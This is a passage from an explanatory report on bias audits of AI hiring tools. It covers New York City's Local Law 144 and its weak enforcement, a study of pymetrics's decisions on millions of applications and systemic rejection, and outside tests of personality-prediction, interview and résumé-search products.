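Applicants do not have to state their race or sex, and many prefer not to. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The rates and impact ratios exclude these applicants. DCWP also forbids employers to infer race or sex, for instance from applicants' names.

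The researchers asked how far the missing people could change the results. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool advanced *s*, and suppose that *m* applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all *m* belong to this group, its true selection rate must lie between two extremes:

s / (n + m) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + m) / (n + m)

The value on the left applies if the tool rejected all of the missing applicants, and the value on the right applies if it advanced them all. Dividing each value by the highest group's reported rate gives lower and upper bounds for the impact ratio.

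Suppose a tool advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the reported ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not give their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 450 / 1,200 = 37.5% and the ratio 0.75. If all 200 were women and the tool advanced them, the rate would be 650 / 1,200 = 54.2% and the ratio 1.08. The published 0.90 could therefore come from a tool that violates the four-fifths rule or from one that slightly favours women.

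Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. This calculation is deliberately extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Under that assumption, only 100 of the 200 missing applicants in the example would be women. If the tool rejected all 100, the women's rate would be 450 / 1,100 = 40.9% and the ratio would be 0.82.

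Even the 28% figure is pessimistic about how the missing applicants fared, because calculating it meant assuming only that their demographic mix was typical, not that the tool advanced them at the usual rate. But the researchers' reading of earlier work suggests that people who withhold their race or sex have a different mix from those who disclose it. The two percentages show how many results the missing data could overturn, not how many tools are estimated to violate the four-fifths rule.

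For small groups, the published ratio may be uninformative. If 5 of the 10 applicants known to be Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander advanced, and the race of another 200 applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between 2% and 98%.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how many applicants with missing demographic data advanced, which the employer already knows. This would narrow the range of possible ratios but would not determine the actual ratio. Suppose 90 of the 200 had advanced, a rate of 45%, close to the rate for everyone else. If all 90 were men and the 110 rejected applicants were women, the women's ratio would still be about 0.75. Encouraging more applicants to provide their demographic data would narrow the range more.

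### "Null compliance"

Wright and colleagues looked at the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

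They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so about 5% of the employers had posted an audit and 3% a notice. Eleven employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use an AEDT, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report where nobody can find it. It may also be breaking the law, knowingly or not. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

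The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send by email. The sample may also be atypical, since it consisted of employers that recruit at an elite university. But the search was probably more thorough than most applicants' would be, as students who found nothing had clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average. Students also mistook other disclosures for audits, and only 31% of the documents they recorded as possible audit reports were what the law requires.

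### Why the record may look better than practice

An employer with a bad result can keep it out of the public record by giving the tool's score less weight and declaring the tool out of scope, or by not posting the audit. Wright and colleagues calculate that a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, whereas publishing a low ratio might invite a discrimination suit that costs much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk the fine.

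Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city. The law does not require vendors to publish audits, but those with good results can publish them as advertising.

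Even a little selection of this kind can greatly reduce the share of published audits that show a low ratio. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and 40 of them get a low ratio. If half of the other 60 publish their audits but only four of the 40 do, the public sees 34 audits, of which about 12% show a low ratio, compared with 40% of all the audits conducted.

Nobody knows how strong the real effect is. According to Wright and colleagues, the auditors interviewed for the other study believed that many AEDTs on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. The auditors have seen unpublished results, so their impression deserves some weight, but some also sell help with fixing biased tools. Treating the published record as a sample biased in the tools' favour is safer than guessing at a true rate.

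### How auditors see their work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who carried out audits or offered related services between July and December 2023. The interviewees' main difficulty was getting data. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some vendors cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the necessary data.

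Some employers were also reluctant, and supplied little data until early results showed a problem. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong file. Other employers believed they could not be biased because they did not collect information on gender or ethnicity.

The same auditor said that the rules left so much freedom over which records to use that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick ones that gave excellent results. Interviewees said that some auditors inferred applicants' race or gender from their names, although DCWP forbids it. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were men and half women, which makes any comparison between them meaningless. The researchers also heard that some employers had their own staff do the audit because they considered another department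 independent, although DCWP's guide says it is not.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor should advise clients. Some advised clients on how to reduce bias and saw no conflict with independence. Others thought that an auditor should only inspect and report, as in financial auditing, and avoided calling themselves auditors because they wanted to give advice.

Most interviewees still approved of the law's aims. One compared it to a "first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to be made before the better ones. Interviewees said the law had made companies write down what their tools do and had given employees outside the technical teams a say in how their company uses AI. Auditors could often persuade a client to improve its data records more generally by bringing up the law. Some interviewees also said a published ratio could serve as evidence in a lawsuit, though another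 doubted that a job seeker could ever meet the burden of proof.

Wright and colleagues partly agree. They think the law is most likely to change practice by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. The one company that had stopped using its tools in the city is evidence for this. Whether its applicants there are better off depends on how the people who replaced the software make decisions, and no law requires employers to publish an audit of those decisions.

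### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how well DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the Comptroller's office judged the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 line to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

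DCWP had also reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. DCWP staff had not used the department's own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could show how many other employers should have published one but had not.

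Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, the firm that audited the HireVue tools described above, and DCI benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. But their account matches the law firm's on the main findings. They also report that the Comptroller thought DCWP could investigate without a complaint, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such power.

In its response, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had concentrated on complaints because its resources were limited. Since so few complaints got through, one would expect a lack of evidence. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, closer reviews of published audits, interviews, and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why it received so few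 complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff identified.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of DCWP in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that it is scrutinising algorithmic decision-making, among other areas. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine has also emphasised enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy. A larger research staff could help the department look for employers that have published no bias audit, a search it had refused to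 do a year earlier.

The audit requirement has stayed the same. In August 2026, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the 2023 rule and mentioned no amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but adds no duties for private employers.

Newer laws elsewhere have different and, in some respects, broader requirements. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, the National Law Review (2026) reports, but it does not require a published audit. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, do not require one either, though an employer's testing for bias can count as evidence in a discrimination case. Colorado's 2024 act, as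 passed, required yearly impact assessments of high-risk systems, but legislators later postponed it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires providers to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Those requirements could cover missed applicants and sensitivity to wording, but the act does not specify a test for either.

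## Four years of decisions from one vendor, pymetrics

New York's published audits mostly report totals. To see the results for each position, Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics's decisions on about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Pymetrics had already let another group of academics inspect how it built its models and tested them before release, and the group reported that pymetrics passed the audit. Bommasani and colleagues instead analysed decisions about real applicants.

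### How pymetrics scored applicants

Applicants played pymetrics's games online or in an app. One game, which involved popping balloons, was meant to measure risk tolerance. Pymetrics turned each person's play into numerical measures, 64 of them in the code the first group examined. It kept the results for 330 days, so someone who applied to a second client within that time got a new score from the old games.

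The model that pymetrics had trained on a client's current employees then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. By default, a score of 0.5 or more meant "recommend", and on average 58.2% of a position's applicants reached that threshold. Some clients preferred three or five tiers to two.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics tested a model for disparate impact before releasing it. The company assembled a test group, typically of more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group. If any group's pass rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the data scientist looked for another combination of game measures. If no combination worked, pymetrics released no model. The company said it also checked released models against real applicants and replaced any that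 failed.

### The 2020 audit that pymetrics paid for

Wilson's team at Northeastern University examined this process in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics gave the team its source code, seven completed model-building files and the full data behind one of them. The auditors asked five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or gender as inputs?
- Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated data?
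- Could an employee release a biased model, by mistake or on purpose?
- Did the handling of missing data distort the test?

The code was correct, and the models did not use race or gender. The auditors used invented employee data to try to produce a biased model that would pass, but they failed. The software would have allowed an employee to release an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. Missing data were more common in some groups than others, but different ways of filling the gaps barely changed the impact ratios. The model they tested most closely passed the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

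The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they had agreed in advance to limit what the audit covered. They would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender. They also did not examine the company's checks on real applicants, or whether the games predicted job performance. Wilson repeated the last point to HR Brew in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

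The audit's independence is open to question because pymetrics paid for it and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The auditors argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them. Pymetrics paid the university before seeing any results, did not know the tests in advance and could not veto publication. It did have 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly. According to the paper, the company's employees did not alter the methods or results. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson posted the contract, the budget, a lightly redacted report and an agreement not to work for the company's competitors.

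These safeguards are stronger than those most of the auditors in New York described. The audit's narrow scope is a bigger problem, because a company can advertise a pass without explaining what the auditors left out. HireVue was accused of this in 2021, when it publicised an audit of a single test for early-career applicants, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021). Pymetrics's founder, Frida Polli, told Axios in *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* that the company had hired the Northeastern team to ensure that its tests did not produce a disparate impact. The team checked the safeguards against disparate impact but did not measure what happened to applicants.

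Bommasani and colleagues had a similar agreement for their later study. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not edit or block the findings.

### Selection rates for each position

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics's researchers had published a similar result in 2023.

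But the 1978 federal guidelines compare groups job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a disparate impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference from the most selected group was statistically significant.

| Group | Positions tested | Disparate impact before correction | Disparate impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
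|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The correction is needed because anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some significant differences by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the differences it accepts. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the tool treated both groups alike. The method ranks the p-values of all *m* tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* for which

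p-value at rank k ≤ 0.05 × k / m

It accepts the differences ranked 1 to *k*. Suppose an analyst tests ten positions and five have p-values below 0.05: 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. Their limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so it accepts only the first three.

The researchers think the uncorrected figures may matter just as much legally, since an enforcement agency could choose to investigate only the employers with poor ratios. But neither set of figures accounts for the role of chance in comparing each group with whichever group happened to do best.

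Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, 25.87% of their total, to the 82 positions that had a disparate impact against them after correction, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Asian applicants sent 115,317 applications, about 15% of their total, to the 47 positions that had a disparate impact against them after correction, and 18.53% of Asian applicants applied to at least one. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.

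The researchers calculated that if pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to the 82 positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. That is 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants, not the full quarter that went to these positions, since many of those would have failed anyway. It also implies a large average gap in recommendation rates at these positions, about 29 percentage points (11,513 / 39,986). For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or 3.75% of their total, with an average gap of about 25 points.

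After correction, 17% of the computing and mathematical positions tested had a disparate impact against Black applicants, compared with 14% in business and finance and 3% in sales. The computing figure comes from only 48 positions and the sales figure from only 64, and about half of all positions had no occupation code.

Gaps between men and women were rarer. Fewer than 2% of positions had a disparate impact against women, and only one position had a disparate impact against men. But the researchers also compared combinations of race and gender, which the 2020 audit had left out, and found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with a disparate impact against Black women.

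### How pooling hides a gap

As in the earlier example of two employers that share an audit, pooling positions can hide large gaps at a few of them among small gaps at many others. It can even hide a gap that exists at every position, if groups apply to different jobs. Suppose that the tool recommends 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants for position A, and 40% and 30% for position B. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.75 for both. But if 800 Black applicants apply for A and 200 for B, while 300 White applicants apply for A and 700 for B, the tool recommends 540 of the 1,000 Black applicants and 520 of the 1,000 White ones, so it appears to favour Black applicants slightly.

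Opposite biases can also cancel out. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, researcher Sarah Bana gave the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. She said this was roughly what she and her colleagues found. However, only four positions had a disparate impact against White applicants after correction, so large gaps in opposite directions cannot have been common. More of the difference probably comes from small gaps diluting large ones.

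New York's rules allow auditors to pool data in this way, and pymetrics's own audit did. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications from 2022, the last year of the researchers' data, for employers with a presence in the city. It reports impact ratios of 0.915 for Black and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and an overall result of "PASS". It leaves out 200,486 applicants of unknown race and gender. Its tables also contain an error. They list 237,416 men in the breakdown by race but only 197,821 in total, possibly because someone swapped the labels for men and women.

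### Why tested models could still produce gaps

Pymetrics tested its models on people from its database, with equal numbers from each racial group, but the applicants for a particular position could be quite different. A model might have a ratio of 0.85 in the test group and 0.70 among recent graduates applying to a London bank. Wilson and colleagues had anticipated this problem and considered the company's later checks on real applicants a reasonable safeguard, although they did not audit those checks. The later study does not report whether pymetrics noticed the failing models or replaced them.

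The games may also measure things that differ between groups. Bana suspects that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, much as the word "volunteered" in a résumé can be a proxy for gender. She repeated a friend's observation that risk aversion looks different for someone at the poverty line than for someone who has never missed a meal. The 2020 audit gives this idea some support, since Wilson and colleagues found significant differences between men and women on 19 of the 64 game measures, and between pairs of racial groups in 112 of 640 comparisons. Bana also points out that pymetrics trained its models on clients' existing employees, who may not have been diverse. She stresses that the study contains no evidence about causes.

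### Missing data on race and country

About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data did not report their race. Pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The figures may differ because employers could stop pymetrics from asking.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted both the positions with a disparate impact and the people affected, because they could not count applicants of unknown race or test positions where few applicants reported their race. They are probably right about the totals. But the percentages could be too high or too low, because applicants who report their race may do better or worse than those who don't, and the untested positions may differ from the tested ones.

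The researchers also applied a US standard to applicants worldwide. Only 16% reported living in the United States, over half gave no country, and London was the most common city, so some of the positions may be outside US law. For positions that US law does cover, the employer could still defend a low ratio by showing that the test was job-related.

### Rejection from every position

When many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture. One concern is systemic rejection, in which an applicant is turned down for every position they apply to. Some people would have this experience even if employers made unrelated decisions, so Bommasani and colleagues first calculated how many to expect by chance. If an applicant applies to *k* positions with selection rates s₁ to s_k, and the decisions are independent, then

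probability of rejection from all k = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If pymetrics recommends 60%, 50% and 70% of the applicants for three positions, and the decisions are independent, someone who applies to all three has a 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6% chance of not being recommended for any of them. The researchers averaged this probability over all applicants with the same number of applications and compared it with the share whom pymetrics did not recommend for any position.

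Overall, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. By a rough calculation, if every position had that rejection rate and the outcomes were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have received no recommendations, as would about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The actual shares were 10% and 4%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the observed share for every number of applications.

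The 4% figure represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The evidence from the 35,712 people who applied to four is stronger, as about 3,600 of them got no recommendation. But 84% of all applicants applied to only one position.

The researchers found 42 models that were each used by two companies. An applicant to both companies would get the same score twice, but very few people had applied to both. More often, different models gave similar weights to the same stored game results. Some people may also have applied for several positions at one employer. Pymetrics used about 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some of these applicants were probably scored by the same model more than once.

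### A comparison with fictitious applicants

To find out whether systemic rejection is just as common without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). Between October 2019 and April 2021, Kline and colleagues had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and recorded which applications led to a callback. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person.

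Here the independence formula worked well. Of 318 fictitious people with four applications, 28.9% got no callback, while the formula predicted 33.3%. Of 124 with ten applications, 3.2% got none, while the formula predicted 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be a distinctive feature of centralised algorithmic screening.

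The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline, Rose and Walters designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, and many employers are likely to reject a weak applicant even if they share no software. The experiment removed most of that variation, so the employers' decisions in it should look close to independent even if decisions about real applicants are not. A better comparison would follow real applicants through employers that use different screening methods.

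For the same reason, independence between employers' decisions is not an ideal. Suppose half of all applicants can do a certain job, and every employer has a perfect test for it. Every employer would then reject the unqualified half without making a mistake. The excess at pymetrics is harmful to the extent that the models repeatedly rejected people who could have done the work, and the data cannot show how often that happened.

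### Would applying more widely help?

Since the models always give the same score to the same game results, the researchers could test how people would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their results through 495 models, which worked for 939 of the applicants. Each of the 939 got a recommendation from at least 52 models, or 11% of the total.

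Nobody applies to every kind of job, so the researchers also tried a more realistic pool. For each person, they took the models that person had faced and added any model that shared at least one other applicant with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's pool and counted how many people would get no recommendation.

If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough to bring the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1%, but in the simulation it took 25. Repeated use of the same model cannot explain the difference, because each draw was a different model. Applicants might need even more applications in practice, because several positions can share a model and a recommendation does not guarantee an interview.

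### The vendor's response

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that it "proactively" removed bias from each algorithm to comply with federal rules. Bana told Marketplace, in *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*, that the company actively works to eliminate bias but still ended up with a racially biased algorithm.

Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and Marketplace could not reach pymetrics. The data agreement entitled the company to have the paper describe any attempt to fix the problems, but the paper describes none.

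The company continues to publish favourable audits. A summary for applicants, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, reports that in 2024 Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the large racial groups, at 59.0%, and Asian applicants had an impact ratio of 0.914. It concludes that the assessments are fair. Because the figures are again pooled, readers cannot tell whether the models have improved since 2022 or Black applicants applied to different positions.

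### No record of job performance

The pymetrics data do not show who was hired or how well they did, so nobody can use them to estimate recall, precision or validity. Pymetrics had shown the 2020 auditors a confidential presentation of studies of its games' validity, and the auditors urged the company to publish the results. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage and see how they do.

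Nor can the data show whether wording affects an applicant's chances, because the models scored games rather than résumés.

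## Outside tests of commercial products

Researchers could study pymetrics closely because the company shared its code and records. Outsiders can test other products by buying a subscription or posting a fake job, then submitting material they control and comparing the results. But these testers usually do not know how the model works, when the vendor last changed it or whom employers hired.

Outside tests of commercial hiring products have found three kinds of failure. A product's output is unstable if the same person gets a different score for no good reason, such as saving a résumé in another file format. It is irrelevant if it depends on something unrelated to the job, such as the furniture behind a candidate in a video. It is unequal if one group fares worse than another with similar qualifications. A product can fail in one way but not another. Software that scored everyone by height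 would be stable, but its scores would be irrelevant to most jobs and lower on average for women.

### Unstable personality scores

Humantic AI and Crystal sold software that predicts a candidate's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Employers could use either to rank candidates by how closely they matched an ideal personality. Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested both products between November 2020 and September 2021, paying about $3,000 for subscriptions (*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, 2022). They recruited 94 volunteers, of whom 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles. The volunteers were 26 years old on average and 60% were Asian, so they were not typical of job applicants.

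The researchers tested whether the scores stayed the same when nothing relevant had changed, which psychologists call reliability, or test-retest reliability when only the time of the test differs. They did not test validity, which is whether the scores described people correctly. Reliability is necessary for a valid measure of personality, but not sufficient.

The main measure was rank-order stability, the correlation between the candidates' order in two rounds of scoring. If there are no ties, a rank correlation is

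r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. r is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. Suppose five candidates rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the first round and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 in the second. The squared differences add up to 4, so r = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

Following a standard textbook, Rhea and colleagues treated a correlation of 0.90 between two rounds of scores as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as desirable. Even at 0.90, if scores are normally distributed and an employer advances the top tenth, only about 69% of the people who advance in one round would also advance in the other. At 0.50, about 32% would.

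The researchers also measured locational stability, which is whether one version of the input generally produced higher scores than the other. If every LinkedIn profile scored ten points more than the same person's résumé, the two sets of scores would rank people identically, with a correlation of 1. But in a ranking that mixed both sources, candidates scored on their LinkedIn profiles would have an unfair advantage.

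The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the personality traits that each product scored.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Nothing (same résumé, scored again at once) | Identical | Above 0.95 |
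| Nothing (same résumé, 31 days later) | Identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Time (same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later) | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal always gave the same text the same scores, so the score differences between PDF and plain-text versions of a résumé were not random. Its scores for two traits fell into separate clusters, and changing the format moved some people from one cluster to another. Humantic AI handled PDF and Word files almost identically, but it sometimes gave the same résumé different scores, even when the researchers submitted it twice in a row. These changes were tiny and affected at most three people.

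Both products failed badly when the researchers compared scores from résumés with scores from LinkedIn profiles. For Crystal, they scored both documents on the same day, so an update to the model cannot explain the difference. The Humantic AI figures come from only 27 people, because the other résumés contained LinkedIn links that affected the result. With so few people the exact correlations are uncertain, but they are far below 0.90. The inconsistency matters even if a résumé and a profile contain different information, because both products let employers rank candidates scored from one against candidates scored from the other.

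The figures for LinkedIn profiles scored months apart are harder to interpret because people may have edited their profiles and the vendors may have changed their models. Neither vendor published a schedule of model updates.

Humantic AI's problem with LinkedIn links arose because the software stored the connection between a link and an email address in the same document. It then gave the same personality profile whenever it encountered that address again. When the researchers submitted pages that were blank except for an email address, they got back the profile from LinkedIn. In one case the software connected a volunteer's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the volunteer had listed as a reference. The researchers also changed the score for the LinkedIn profile itself by submitting a linked résumé containing words such as "sneaky" and "adversarial". Humantic AI's website offered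 a way to opt out, but it seemed not to work.

A week into the test, Humantic AI noticed what the researchers were doing and offered to collaborate. They declined in order to stay independent, although collaboration might have given them access to the model. They had no reason to think the company changed its software in response, but could not rule it out. The results describe both products as they were in 2020 and 2021, so an employer considering either one now would need a new test.

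### Scores that have little to do with the job

Even a stable personality score is useful to an employer only if it helps predict job performance. Humantic AI advertised 80% to 100% accuracy and Crystal advertised 80%, but neither explained in detail how it got these figures. Both scored candidates on DiSC, which measures dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Rhea and colleagues point out that DiSC's own website says its scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening". Humantic AI also scored the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied much more than DiSC, though they disagree about how well these traits predict job performance.

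Journalists have tested interview products by changing details that should not matter. In 2021, the German public broadcaster Bavarian Broadcasting examined Retorio, software that estimates personality traits from short videos. An actress gave the same answers with different accessories and backgrounds. Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf behind her each changed her scores. The test does not show whether these details would affect other people's scores as much.

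MIT Technology Review tested two other products, MyInterview and Curious Thing, in the same year. The reporters advertised a fake job for an office administrator and researcher on both platforms, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Danke for the Interview*. Their candidate answered the interview questions by reading aloud a German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics. Downes reports in *We tested AI interview tools. This is what we found* that Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English competence. MyInterview said its software had drawn personality traits from her voice rather than her words.

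Curious Thing gave a respectable English score to a candidate who spoke no English in the interview. One such case cannot establish how often the product misjudged ordinary applicants. Estimating its recall, the share of competent English speakers it correctly identifies, would take many speakers whose English an examiner had already graded. A score based on tone of voice, which is how MyInterview explained its result, could be consistent from one interview to the next and still be irrelevant to office work.

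### Men and women in candidate searches

Recruiters also use résumé search engines to find people who have not applied for the job. For *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) collected results from three of these engines (Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder) for 35 job titles in 20 US cities. The results covered about 855,000 candidates, and the researchers inferred each candidate's gender.

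To separate the effect of gender from differences in experience or occupation, the researchers fitted a regression model that estimated how rank varied with gender among candidates who were alike in education, experience, job title, skills and the date they had last updated their résumés. As a check, they repeated the analysis with only men and women who closely matched on these features. On Indeed, for example, they could match 9,375 of the 29,840 men and 9,255 of the 30,012 women in the top 100 results.

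Among matched candidates in the top 100, a man's rank number was about 3.5% lower than a similar woman's on Indeed and Monster and about 3.7% lower on CareerBuilder. If she was 30th, he would be about 29th. These percentages come from a model of the base-2 logarithm of rank, in which the coefficient for being male was −0.051 on Indeed and Monster and −0.055 on CareerBuilder. Across three sites, two lengths of list, and matched and unmatched candidates, all 12 estimates favoured men and 11 were statistically significant.

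Chen and colleagues found a small but consistent ranking disadvantage for women on the hiring sites they tested. A woman could lose an opportunity if she ranked just below the point where a recruiter stopped reading, but the effect would rarely matter otherwise. In controlled experiments, the researchers found that the sites did not use inferred gender as an explicit ranking feature, so a feature they had not measured may have acted as a proxy for gender.

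Other features had a much larger effect. In Indeed's top 100, the difference between the earliest and latest résumé modification dates changed a candidate's rank by a factor of about four, while a job title that fully matched the search improved it by a factor of only about 1.4. A recent edit may indicate that someone is looking for work, but it is not a qualification. On Monster and CareerBuilder, the job title mattered much more than the modification date. Years of experience improved a candidate's rank on Monster and slightly worsened it on Indeed.

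*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) tested LinkedIn's tool for ranking members for recruiters. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected rankings of about 26,000 people from 78 searches. They used a cheaper version of LinkedIn's recruiting service and didn't tell the company. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and the results matched their manual labels for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked.

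The researchers compared women's share of the first *k* results with their share of everyone the search returned. One of their measures is

skew at k = ln(share of the first k results / share of all results)

If women make up 40% of all results and 32% of the first 25, the skew is ln(0.32 / 0.40) = −0.22. A skew of zero means that women's share is the same in both groups. In nearly every search for a specific position, women were under-represented in the first 25 results. The gap had almost disappeared by about the 75th to 100th result.

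The effect of unequal ranking depends on how many results the recruiter reads. Suppose a search returns 60 women and 140 men, with 5 women and 20 men in the first 25 results. A recruiter who reads only those 25 sees 8.3% of the women and 14.3% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.58. If the first 100 results include 29 women and 71 men, a recruiter who reads all 100 sees 48.3% of the women and 50.7% of the men, and the ratio rises to 0.95.

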